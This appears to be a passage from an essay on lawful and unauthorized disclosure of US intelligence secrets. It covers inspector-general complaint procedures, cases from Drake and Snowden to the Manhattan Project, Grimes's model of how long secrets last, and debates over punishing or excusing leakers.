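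The Trump administration now calls the episode a conspiracy. ODNI's press release *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) criticizes Atkinson for relying on second-hand testimony and reports that the complainant had hidden an earlier contact with Democratic congressional staff. Hiding the contact was wrong, but the second-hand testimony matters less because the White House's own record showed Trump raising Biden with Ukraine's president. The case is the best evidence that the procedure can work against a president's wishes. But it depended on an inspector general who would defy his superiors, and it concerned a phone call, not a classified program that lawyers and committees had already approved.

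Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent. That stops the Justice Department from overruling them, but it also makes the choice of inspector general more important.

In May 2025 an anonymous insider accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, of withholding classified information for political reasons, and accused her lawyers of failing to report a possible crime. The acting inspector general found the first accusation not credible and could not assess the second. Lawmakers first saw the complaint in February 2026, around the time *The Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence. *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the Republican chairmen of both intelligence committees dismissed the complaint as politically motivated. Senator Mark Warner, the senior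 Democrat on the Senate committee, said that the law had required Gabbard's office to send it to Congress within 21 days. Her office replied that the complaint was so highly classified that it needed a long review.

The 21 days apply only to complaints the inspector general finds credible. Otherwise, the complainant has to wait for the director's instructions on how to contact the committees, and DeVine lists no deadline for giving them. In this case the director was also the person accused. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), the complainant still had no instructions in late February. The executive had also refused to show congressional leaders the unredacted intelligence report behind the complaint, citing executive privilege. Congress could not check the accusation against the evidence, though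 the chairmen may be right that it was baseless.

Christopher Fox, a former aide in Gabbard's office, was her inspector general by then, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). Fox forwarded the complaint but said he would not have classed it as urgent. His office's diagram of the procedure shows the process ending when a complaint is found not to be urgent. DeVine reads the 1998 law differently and thinks Congress wanted employees to be able to reach the committees even if their complaints did not meet the definition of urgent.

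Fox's office received seven urgent-concern complaints in the six months to March 2026 and sent none to Congress. It decided that three did not meet the definition of an urgent concern and that two came from people with no right to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. Some complaints probably deserved to fail, since one was about the handling of an employment grievance. The lack of referrals is therefore poor evidence of a cover-up, though it suggests that few complaints reach Congress.

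### What happens to people who report

The 1998 law created the procedure without protecting anyone who used it. President Obama issued the first specific protections in 2012, and Congress wrote them into law in 2014 and extended them to employees who go straight to an intelligence committee. None of these protections cover employees who disclose classified information to the press. An employee who loses a security clearance in retaliation cannot sue. An inspector general who finds retaliation can only recommend a remedy, which the agency head may reject. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, calls the protections "toothless" for this reason.

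Fox's office closed six retaliation cases in the half year to March 2026. It rejected five and partly upheld one, from an employee who said managers had twice denied a promotion. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023, so those employees had waited about two years or more for an answer. People who lose at their own agency can ask an outside panel to review their case, and 28 such requests were still under evaluation. Six cases are too few to show whether the complaints were weak or such cases are too hard to win, but the delay alone would put many people off.

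Thomas Drake's case is the usual warning against relying on lawful channels. Drake, a senior NSA official, objected to the agency's surveillance of Americans after September 11 and to Trailblazer, an expensive and failing data-analysis program. He took his concerns to his superiors, to the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department, and to congressional staff. In 2002, several former colleagues and a House staff member filed a complaint about Trailblazer with the Defense Department's inspector general, and Drake was a main source for it. The resulting audit largely supported them, but it was classified.

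Drake later contacted a *Baltimore Sun* reporter and has always said he gave her nothing classified. In 2007 the FBI searched his home and the homes of people who had made the complaint. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with ten felonies, including five Espionage Act counts for keeping documents. They dropped all ten the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misusing a government computer. He received probation but lost his career in intelligence.

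An NSA employee who followed Drake's case could reasonably conclude that an official complaint would make her a suspect the next time a secret appeared in the press. A defender of lawful channels can say that the audit vindicated Drake and that his legal trouble came from talking to a reporter. But that doesn't explain the searches of the others' homes, since prosecutors never charged any of them, and Drake's lawyers said that some of the papers in his indictment related to his work with the inspector general.

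### Inspectors general since 2025

In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. They included the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office also oversees the NSA. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. In *Who watches the watchdogs?*, Newhouse (2026) puts the number dismissed by June 2026 at nearly 20 and notes that the administration had also held up money for the council that coordinates inspectors general.

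Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, found that inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, compared with the same months of 2020 to 2024. Most of that work has nothing to do with secret programs, so the figures provide little direct evidence about intelligence.

Employees still take complaints to the intelligence inspector general. Fox's office opened 318 in six months, more than in any of the six previous half-years, although about a third came from private citizens. But there is more reason than before to doubt that the person who receives a complaint will pursue it against the president's appointees.

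### Senators who knew

By 2011 Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, knew that the government was using a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' telephone records. On the Senate floor he could say only that people would be stunned and angry when they found out. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and added, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question the day before, and afterwards they asked Clapper's office to correct the answer. The public record was not corrected until Snowden's disclosures that June.

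Wyden could have gone further in two ways. Senate rules let the intelligence committee vote to release classified information, with the full Senate deciding if the president objects, but most of the committee supported the program. He could also have described the program on the floor, where the Constitution protected him from prosecution. But the Senate could then have removed him from the committee or even expelled him. The agencies might also have become less willing to brief the committee, which Fulbright's aide had feared in 1969.

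Senator Gravel took that risk in 1971. Unable to read the Pentagon Papers on the Senate floor, he called a night meeting of the Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds, which he chaired. He read aloud for hours and put about 4,100 pages into its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution protected him and the aide who helped with the hearing, but not their arrangements with a private publisher. The Senate did not punish him. But Gravel had the papers only because of an illegal disclosure. Newspapers had also already been publishing them, so the Senate's leniency is weak evidence of how it would treat a member who exposed a program that was still secret.

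How closely Congress investigates also depends on which party controls it. When Warner and his fellow Democrats asked for the report behind the Gabbard complaint, they were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing to investigate the administration's handling of the spy agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Even then, Torti (2026), in *You may be the key to oversight*, expects Congress to depend on civil servants who come forward.

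### Courts and records requests

A court can rule only on a case that somebody brings, and people who sue over a secret program usually cannot prove that it affected them. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance for that reason in February 2013. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the Justice Department was not then giving criminal defendants the legally required notice when evidence against them came from such surveillance. The people with the best grounds to challenge the program therefore didn't know they had those grounds.

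The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, sees classified programs, but in those years it normally heard only the government's side. It had repeatedly approved the collection of telephone records. Manosevitz reports that Sagar does not want judges to weigh the harms and benefits of disclosure more aggressively, because he thinks this would politicize the courts.

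Freedom-of-information requests cannot expose a program that nobody outside the government has heard of, but they become more useful once people know roughly what to ask for.

### Whether overseers act only after a leak

Sagar argues that leaks prompt Congress and the courts to act, and that without leaks lawmakers seldom uncover what a president has decided to hide. The origin of the congressional intelligence committees supports his view. Congress set them up after inquiries in 1975 and 1976 into abuses by the CIA and FBI, and those inquiries followed newspaper stories based on leaks.

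But lawful oversight has also found serious abuses without that help:

- **FBI records demands.** In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, reported that the FBI had misused national security letters, which demand private records without a judge's approval. Agents had also obtained telephone records by citing emergencies that often did not exist. Congress had ordered the audit, and Fine published the results.
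- **CIA interrogation.** The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began reviewing the agency's secret prisons in January 2003, after its own officers raised concerns. His 2004 report found that interrogators had used methods that the Justice Department had not approved. The agency suspended its harshest techniques while it sought new legal advice.
- **Abu Ghraib.** Joseph Darby, a soldier at the prison, gave photographs of the abuse to Army investigators in January 2004. The Army had a criminal investigation under way more than three months before the press published the pictures.
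- **Telephone records.** In 2009 the surveillance court learned from the Justice Department that the NSA had been searching its database of telephone records in ways that the court had forbidden. Judge Reggie Walton required the agency to get the court's approval for searches until it had fixed the problem.

These cases show that overseers sometimes act before a leak alerts them. Sagar's record may undercount their successes, because when a secret court or committee stops an abuse, the abuse usually stays secret. Walton's orders became public only after Snowden's disclosures, and similar orders may still be secret.

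In all four cases, however, the overseers were enforcing rules that people had broken. Walton restricted the searches but let the NSA keep collecting the records. The Justice Department approved the CIA's harsh methods again in 2005, and the prisons remained open. The public could not read most of Helgerson's report until 2009, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit and long after leaks had exposed the prisons. Fine told the public promptly, but he was examining a power that Congress had granted in a published law. Sagar is wrong about how well overseers can detect misconduct inside a program they know about, but he is much closer to right about whether they will tell citizens that the program exists.

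### What Snowden could have done

Officials said in 2013 that Snowden should have used lawful channels. He has said he raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA released one email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. It said it had found no complaint from him about surveillance.

Both sides are partly right about the law. The 1998 procedure was open to contractors like Snowden, so he could have filed a complaint. But Obama's 2012 directive did not protect contractors from retaliation, and DeVine notes that they had no specific statutory protection until January 2018. Filing one would have risked his job and clearance.

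A complaint from Snowden about the telephone-records program would probably have failed. The program's overseers had already approved it, so an inspector general could easily have treated his objection as a difference of opinion about policy. A complaint about Clapper's testimony would have been much stronger, because the legal definition of an urgent concern expressly includes a false statement to Congress. If everyone had followed the procedure, that complaint would have reached the intelligence committees within three weeks, but the committees already knew Clapper's answer was false.

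## What leaks have exposed, what they have missed and what they have cost

Lawful channels would probably have left the telephone-records program secret, so it matters how well unauthorized disclosure works as a check. A good check would come reliably and soon, reveal what citizens need to judge a program and little else, and do little damage.

Nobody can directly measure how reliably leaks expose secret programs, because nobody can count the secrets that have never come out. The damage leaks cause is also hard to establish. Officials usually predict it before publication and assert it afterwards, but the evidence stays classified, so citizens can weigh only what they have been shown. Sagar points out that agencies have reasons to hide their losses, but officials also have reasons to exaggerate them.

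### Warrantless wiretapping

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept the international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The program stayed secret until James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed it in *The New York Times* on December 16, 2005.

More than a third of that time passed after a source had called the newspaper. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, first contacted Lichtblau in the summer of 2004, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. The reporters had done much of their research before that November's presidential election, NPR (2005) reported, but the editors held the article after officials told them it would make terrorists harder to track. When the *Times* published, it said it had waited "a year." The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story* pointed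 out that this statement did not mention the election. Bill Keller, the executive editor, later confirmed that the decisive discussion took place "right on the eve of the election," according to Democracy Now!'s *New York Times Admits Holding NSA Story Until After '04 Election* (2006).

In April 2004 Bush assured an audience in Buffalo that a wiretap still required a court order. Voters voted that November without knowing this was false, although a major newspaper had evidence that it was.

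Risen eventually put the story in a book due out in January 2006. He recalled that his editors "thought I was being insubordinate", according to WGBH (2014). The *Times* published the story weeks before the book came out, despite a personal appeal from Bush. Keller denied that the book had determined the timing and said that further reporting had shown him how sharply the program had divided lawyers inside the administration. Even if Keller is right, the public had to wait another 18 months for an important story after a source had come forward with it.

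The article then had large effects. In January 2007 the administration placed the surveillance under the authority of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In 2008 Congress passed a law allowing the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. The law also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their past help to the NSA. Many opponents had wanted Congress to end the program, and were dismayed when Congress legalized much of it. But legislators had at least debated and voted on the surveillance, which most of them could not have done before the article.

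The same law required inspectors general from five agencies to investigate the original program. According to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), they criticized the legal memos behind it and found that it had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear.

The government has not publicly identified an investigation that the article ruined. Keller said the article exposed no methods or capabilities that were not already public. This is plausible, because terrorists already had to assume that the United States might be listening, and the secret was that no judge had approved the surveillance.

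### The CIA's secret prisons

The CIA opened its first secret prison in Thailand in 2002. Dana Priest described the prison network in *The Washington Post* on November 2, 2005, about three and a half years later. By then the agency had held more than a hundred people.

At the request of senior officials, the *Post* did not name the Eastern European countries that had hosted prisons. Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania within days. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, one host government gave the CIA only hours to close its site, and the agency moved the prisoners elsewhere. In September 2006 Bush acknowledged the program and sent 14 prisoners to Guantánamo Bay. Most members of the Senate committee were first briefed on the program that day, ten months after the *Post* reported it.

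The committee concluded that the program had effectively ended by 2006, and cited unauthorized press disclosures as one reason, along with other governments' reluctance to help and concerns about legality and oversight. The CIA took only two more prisoners before Barack Obama ordered the sites closed in January 2009. The prisons had stayed open after the inspector general's 2004 review, so Priest's sources helped achieve something that lawful oversight had not.

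Because of the article, the CIA lost its prisons and some cooperation from foreign governments. People who think the prisons were wrong will not count their closure as a harm, but the loss of cooperation could extend to operations that nobody objects to. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Poland, Romania and Lithuania for their part in the program, which could discourage other governments from giving the CIA secret help. No public evidence ties a death or an attack to the article.

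### Chelsea Manning's files

Manning gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in 2010. They included a video of a July 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act but had not received it when WikiLeaks published it in April 2010. The leaked military logs from Iraq, covering 2004 to 2009, recorded thousands of civilian deaths that were missing from public counts. Iraq Body Count, a group that tracks such deaths, estimated the number at about 15,000. American troops also reported in the logs that Iraqi forces had committed torture, but the troops' orders did not require any further American investigation.

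It is hard to identify an American law or policy that changed as a result. Some of the clearer effects were abroad. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights cited diplomatic cables from the collection when it ruled that Macedonia had handed an innocent German, Khaled el-Masri, to the CIA. Cables describing corruption in the Tunisian president's family circulated shortly before the uprising of December 2010. Some observers credited the cables with helping to cause it, but Tunisians already knew about the corruption, and the uprising began with a street vendor's suicide.

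Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in July 2010 that WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands. The government had a chance to prove this three years later, at Manning's sentencing. Robert Carr, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified that the Taliban had killed one man and linked him to the leaked documents. But Carr conceded that the man's name was not in them, and he knew of no one else whose death the release had caused. The judge disregarded his testimony about the killing.

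Other harms are well documented. The American ambassador to Mexico resigned after a cable showed him criticizing the Mexican army, and Ecuador expelled the American ambassador. In 2011 WikiLeaks published all the cables without removing names. The Ethiopian journalist Argaw Ashine fled his country after officials questioned him about a cable that mentioned him. Pentagon reviewers expected harm to informants in Afghanistan, and the government moved some people named in the files to keep them safe.

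Manning's disclosure was too broad. The public learned something important about the wars from the video and the casualty records, but Manning could have released those without also releasing a quarter of a million cables, many of them about unrelated subjects.

### Edward Snowden and the telephone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in October 2001, as part of the same secret program as the warrantless wiretapping. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. Snowden disclosed the collection in June 2013, almost twelve years after it began.

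*USA Today* had already reported the collection in May 2006, but two of the three companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their role. Voters who remembered the story had reason to suspect the program existed but could not confirm it. Snowden later leaked a court order addressed to Verizon, and the government acknowledged the program within days.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified information, reviewed the program and reported in January 2014. Its members found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. They also concluded, by three votes to two, that the Patriot Act did not authorize the program and that the government should end it.

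The courts took longer. In December 2013 one federal judge found the program probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it eleven days later. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorized collection on this scale, but did not decide whether the program was constitutional. A second appeals court agreed in 2020 that Congress had not authorized the program.

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The records stayed with the telephone companies, which had to search them when the surveillance court approved a specific request. The law also provided for outside lawyers to argue before the court in important cases and required the government to publish significant rulings, at least in summary. The NSA abandoned the replacement system in 2019. It had cost about $100 million and had only twice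 produced information the FBI did not already have.

These are the clearest benefits of any disclosure since 2001. People with access to the secret evidence found that a program affecting nearly every American had achieved very little, and Congress voted openly to end it. The Justice Department also began telling some criminal defendants that evidence against them came from another form of NSA surveillance, which let them challenge it.

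Snowden also exposed programs that reviewers judged much more favorably. In July 2014 the same board found that the surveillance of foreigners under the 2008 law was valuable and, at its core, lawful. It recommended changes, and Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024. Voters may still benefit from learning about such a program, but that benefit has to outweigh the loss of some useful intelligence.

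Nobody outside the government can say how large that loss was. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that Snowden had done "tremendous damage" and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, but the published version blacked out most of the details. Officials had already overstated the value of the telephone records. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, first linked the agency's surveillance to 54 disrupted terrorist plots, then conceded that the telephone records had been critical in one or two at most. That overstatement is a reason to be cautious about the committee's claim, but not to assume it is false.

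Some of the harm from leaks is public. In January 2014 the *Times* published a document with faulty redactions that exposed the name of an NSA employee and a target in Iraq. In 2015 the European Union's highest court, citing concerns about American surveillance, struck down an agreement that thousands of American companies used to transfer Europeans' data. Reports that the NSA had monitored Angela Merkel's phone damaged relations with Germany. The surveillance itself was partly responsible for the last two harms, but they came about through its disclosure.

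### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret documents in an online chat group for months before they reached a wider public in April 2023. The documents included recent assessments of Ukraine's shortage of air-defense missiles and evidence that the United States had been eavesdropping on South Korean officials. Teixeira wanted to impress his friends. He exposed no wrongdoing, although the documents showed that American officials were more pessimistic about Ukraine's coming offensive than they had sounded in public.

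Teixeira's leak led to no law or policy that gave citizens more control over secret programs. The Pentagon tightened access to documents. The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need but had not properly reported it. American officials had to explain themselves to South Korea and other allies. Ukrainian officials told CNN that they had changed some military plans because of the leak, but nobody has publicly shown that it led to any deaths.

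A careless young man with access to an intelligence network can leak secrets, as Teixeira did, whether or not there is any abuse to expose. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of how well the public can check secret programs.

### Secrets that outlasted elections

Voters can punish or reward a government for a secret policy only if they learn of it before they vote. The table shows how long several important secrets lasted and which presidential elections took place in the meantime.

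| Secret | Began | Became public | Approximate duration | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson administration's conclusion that it would have to bomb North Vietnam | September 1964 | June 1971 | 7 years | 1964, 1968 |
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years | 2004 |
| CIA prisons | 2002 | November 2005 | 3½ years | 2004 |
| Video of the Baghdad helicopter attack | July 2007 | April 2010 | 3 years | 2008 |
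| Bulk collection of telephone records | October 2001 | June 2013, after an unconfirmed report in 2006 | 12 years | 2004, 2008, 2012 |
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | August 1945 | 3 years | 1944 |

The disclosures were still useful despite the delays. The telephone-records program was still running when it was disclosed in 2013, so Congress could end it. But the wiretapping article appeared after Bush's last election, so voters could not hold him responsible at the polls. Disclosure is least effective against a decision that takes effect once and cannot be reversed, such as the decision to use the atomic bomb.

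### The Manhattan Project

No insider told the public about the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program. Americans learned of it on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plants, payroll and labor force to those of the American automobile industry. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts its peak workforce at 125,310. Many workers quit or lost their jobs and were replaced, so he estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project before the end of the war.

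Security officers on the Manhattan Project investigated more than 1,500 cases in which classified information had reached unauthorized people, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most involved careless talk, not deliberate disclosures to the press. In one 1943 case, officers traced a series of sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A newspaper article in March 1944 gave the location of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director. *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that by the summer of 1945, politicians and journalists in Washington treated the Army's work on an atomic weapon as an "open secret."

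Most of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. In 1944 administration officials told seven or eight legislators about the bomb, and the leaders of Congress hid $800 million for it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production." One of these legislators told a journalist, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, took the journalist aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist did not write the story.

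In 1943, when Truman was a senator, his committee on military waste began asking about land purchases in Washington State, where the Army was building a plutonium plant. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he agreed. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Truman did not know that the project existed until he became president in April 1945. Patterson (1945), a War Department memo, describes "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's cost and the lack of official information.

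Soviet intelligence was much better informed. It had learned of British and American interest in a bomb by September 1941, and several of its sources later worked inside the project. Three of them, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, whom declassified records revealed in 2019. Aftergood (2014) reports in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that in 1944 the project's own historians believed security officers had prevented any serious espionage. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* estimates that the spies brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. Stalin had known about the project longer than Truman had when Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had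 a powerful new weapon.

Secrecy did keep German and Japanese spies out, which was its main purpose. That purpose also helps explain why people who learned of the bomb didn't tell the public. Anyone who told American voters would also have told Berlin and Tokyo, whereas a spy could inform Moscow privately. The project's official history attributed its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Many workers also knew nothing important to disclose. The historian of science Steven Shapin explains in *Loose Talk* that the Army told people only what their jobs required, and thousands of them never learned what they were making.

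Germany surrendered in May 1945. On June 11, a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" unknown to the rest of mankind. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they doubted that Americans who understood the weapon's effects would support being the first to use it. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, after which the government could use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

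They said this in a secret report to the government. Other scientists at the laboratory signed a petition, but the Nuclear Museum notes that neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. When officials released the report in 1946, they were still protecting the government's position. They removed a passage warning that a surprise attack could destroy the chances of an international agreement, a cut that Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, calls "strictly political." Someone also inked out a sentence, which Wellerstein later deciphered with some doubt about one word. It expressed a fear that other nations would come to see America as "a nascent Germany."

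A full public debate in July 1945 would have warned Japan and revealed that the United States had very few bombs. Stimson could reasonably have judged those harms too great. But without that debate, and despite over 1,500 security breaches and at least four spies at Los Alamos, the public had no say in a decision that killed more than 100,000 people.

### How long a secret can last

People often dismiss the idea of a large secret program by saying that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016) turned this argument into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, mainly to show that scientists could not have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer.

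1. Each insider has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident.
2. The chance that one insider does not expose it is 1 − *p*. If insiders act independently, the chance that none of *N* insiders does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.
3. Grimes uses that chance as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The probability that the secret comes out within *t* years is then 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

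Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, an NSA program for collecting internet communications, which Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as insiders and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by then. A 50% chance over six years means a yearly rate of about 0.116. Dividing that by 30,000 gives a *p* of about 4 in a million.

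Suppose 125,000 people (*N*), about the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, must keep a secret for three years, and each has a 4 in a million chance (*p*) of exposing it in a given year. The chance that nobody exposes it in a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 0.607, which gives a yearly exposure rate of 0.393. Over three years that rate adds up to 1.18, so the chance that the secret comes out is 1 − exp(−1.18), or about 69 percent.

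Another of Grimes's cases, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, gives a very different *p*. It involved about 500 people and came out after six years, which implies about 245 in a million. The table shows what each value predicts over three years.

| Insiders | Chance of exposure if *p* is 4 in a million | Chance of exposure if *p* is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 69% | 95% |
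| 5,000 | 6% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 3.6% |

In the original model, the probability that a secret had ever come out could fall as insiders died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) later fixed the formula for groups that change in size, in *Correction*. The version above assumes a constant number of insiders, so the correction does not affect it. A smaller flaw remains in that version, which understates the risk for very large groups because the yearly rate can never exceed one, however many people know the secret. If every insider had a separate chance of exposing the secret each year, the figure for 125,000 people would be 78 percent instead of 69.

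A more serious problem is that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which tell us little about those that did not. He recognized that this could make *p* too high, but replied that his other assumptions pushed it down. Counting everyone at the NSA as an insider certainly lowers *p*. If only 300 people had known enough about PRISM to expose it, *p* would be a hundred times larger. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

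The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its members know a secret. The model doesn't determine how many people to count as insiders. At the lower value of *p*, the Manhattan Project was lucky to stay secret if all 125,000 workers count, but its secrecy was to be expected if only 5,000 of them understood the purpose of their work.

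Hagen also rejects the assumption that one disclosure is enough to expose a secret. NSA officials Thomas Drake and William Binney and AT&T technician Mark Klein had all raised alarms about the agency's surveillance, with little effect, before Snowden came forward with documents. In the Tuskegee study, another of Grimes's cases, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades and described the research openly in medical journals. A group of Black professionals sent an editorial condemning the study to the *Times* and the *Post*, and nothing happened, though in the model the secret would have come out at that point.

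Insiders also do not act independently, so a formula that multiplies their separate chances of talking cannot account for reasons they share. Almost everyone who worked on the bomb kept quiet because the country was at war and they believed that talking could kill American soldiers. If they had come to believe that their government was lying to them, many might have become willing to talk at the same time.

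Most of these objections don't undermine the difference between large and small groups, although the members of a small group may all stay silent or all revolt together. For 5,000 insiders, the predicted chance of exposure ranges from 6 percent to 88 percent, depending on which of Grimes's own cases is used to estimate *p*. A secret shared by 50 people would probably last three years even if each person were sixty times as likely to expose it as Grimes assumed.

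## Whether the law should punish, excuse or protect people who disclose secrets

Whether an insider exposes a secret depends partly on what the government can do to her afterwards. American law punishes a source whether or not the public gained from her disclosure. Some people would keep this rule even for disclosures they admire. Others favor a public-interest defense, under which a court acquits or excuses a source if her disclosure did more good than harm. Legislatures could also specify which disclosures are lawful, so that an official knows before she acts whether hers would be.

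The moral tests do not settle whether the law should punish, excuse or protect people who disclose secrets. Sagar, for example, thinks that an official may be right to disclose a secret but that the law should still forbid it.

### Accepting the penalty

John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Two scholars whose book Lawfare reviewed say that writers increasingly place national security whistleblowers in this tradition, even as prosecutors indict more of them. Lawbreakers in that tradition accept the penalty, which Martin Luther King Jr. thought showed "the very highest respect for law." In Just Security, Michael Glennon set out the argument that Snowden should have done the same to prove his sincerity and reaffirm his respect for the law, since he had benefited from the rule of law and did not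 dispute its value.

The penalty also keeps disclosures rare, because an official who expects to go to prison will probably stay quiet about minor grievances. But disclosure then depends on an official's willingness to suffer, which has little to do with how much the public needs to know. A mother of small children may keep silent about torture, while a zealot with no dependents may expose a lawful operation.

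Scheuerman (2014), in *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, argues that Snowden was a civil disobedient even though he fled. Snowden broke secrecy rules to protest against surveillance, much as Black protesters broke trespass laws to protest against segregation. He gave public reasons and said he wanted to improve the NSA rather than destroy it. He had already lost a well-paid job and a comfortable life in Hawaii by going into exile, so he did not need a prison sentence to prove that he was serious. Scheuerman adds that submitting to a trial shows respect for law only if the trial deserves respect, and he thinks a prosecution under a vague statute, with the threat of decades in prison, does not.

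Brownlee (2016), in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, agrees with the conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Rawls required civil disobedients to give fair notice and to accept the legal consequences. Snowden did neither. Even if his trial would have been unfair, he was unwilling to face it. Brownlee would drop both requirements. An official who announced a disclosure in advance would give the authorities time to stop it. In her view, it is enough that lawbreakers act with restraint, explain themselves and do not hide what they did.

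Brownlee is right about Rawls, but calling Snowden a civil disobedient does not settle what the state should do to him. The philosopher Piero Moraro has a more useful proposal. He thinks civil disobedients need not accept punishment but must undergo prosecution, because they owe their fellow citizens an explanation of their actions. Weltman, in *Must I Accept Prosecution for Civil Disobedience?*, replies that they may avoid even the trial if they explain themselves adequately in some other way.

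Moraro's proposal makes sense only if the court will listen to the source's reasons. At Ellsberg's trial, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg later recalled that the prosecutor objected to the question as irrelevant and the judge agreed. A judge may consider a source's reasons when choosing a sentence, but only after a jury has convicted her without weighing them. King's case was different because everyone could see the segregation he was protesting.

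Sources therefore make their case mainly to the executive, which decides whether to offer a plea bargain or a pardon. Bill Clinton pardoned Samuel Morison in 2001, and Barack Obama commuted Chelsea Manning's 35-year sentence in 2017. Scheuerman wanted similar clemency for Snowden, citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that when the law is uncertain, a government should be lenient with citizens who follow their own reasonable reading of it. But clemency depends on who is president, and the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the executive is badly placed to judge disclosures about its own misconduct. The argument for accepting the penalty is a good reason to make sources stand trial, but it does not justify a court's refusal to hear why they made the disclosure.

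### Benkler's public accountability defense

In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler proposes that Congress let courts hear such a defense. He argues that intelligence agencies fall into groupthink and error like other large organizations, but that secrecy protects them from correction. He compares the insider who speaks out to an electric fuse. She knows what the agency is doing but has no authority to stop it, and at some point her conscience leads her to disclose it.

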